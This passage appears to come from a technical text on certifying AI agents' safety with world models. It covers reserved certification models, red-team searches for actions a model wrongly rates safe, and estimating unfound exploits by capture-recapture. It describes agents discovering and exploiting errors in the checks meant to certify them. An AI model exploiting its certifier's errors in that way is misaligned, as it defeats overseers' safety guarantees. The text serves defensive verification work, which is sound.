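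For failures too dangerous to risk in real runs, the last entry will be weak. The overseer can then ask for an error limit that holds in every state, or restrict how far the agent may optimize, for example by limiting retries or keeping its actions close to those of a policy with a known record.

### Keep the certifying model out of training?

A developer can reserve one world model for certification and train the policy with another. This removes the strongest optimization pressure on the certificate, but a policy that never trains with its filter may be unable to continue after the filter intervenes, as in Cao and Bansal's tests. The best compromise may be to train with one filter active, as Eisele and colleagues did, and certify with a separate model.

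The reserved model has to be trained on separate data, because models trained on the same data can share errors, as in the example with the correlation of 0.8. The separation weakens each time the reserved model rejects a version and the developer trains another, because some information about the reserved model's errors gets into the next version. The developer should use the reserved model rarely and count each use in the certificate.

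The opposite strategy is to attack the certifying model before release, by training a policy to find actions that the model rates as safe but that are unsafe in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues put such automated searches at Levels 4 and 5 of their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, and consider at least Level 8 necessary for a strong guarantee. A successful search disproves the certificate, but a failed search is little evidence for it if the agent optimizes harder than the search did. If one action in 10,000 exploits an error, a search that tries 1,000 independent actions has about a 10% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries a million during training is almost certain to find one.

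Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many exploits remain unfound. If one team finds 20 exploits, another finds 15, and 5 are the same, the standard method from wildlife counts estimates 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 exploits in total. The teams have found 30 of them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because easy exploits are more likely to turn up in both searches.

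The developer also has to check each suspected exploit outside the model, in a better simulator or in a staged scene with props. Confirmed exploits can be added to the training data, as Hansen and Wang did with the errors their search found, but the retrained model will have errors of its own. The developer then has to repeat the attack, and also the real runs if the policy has changed.
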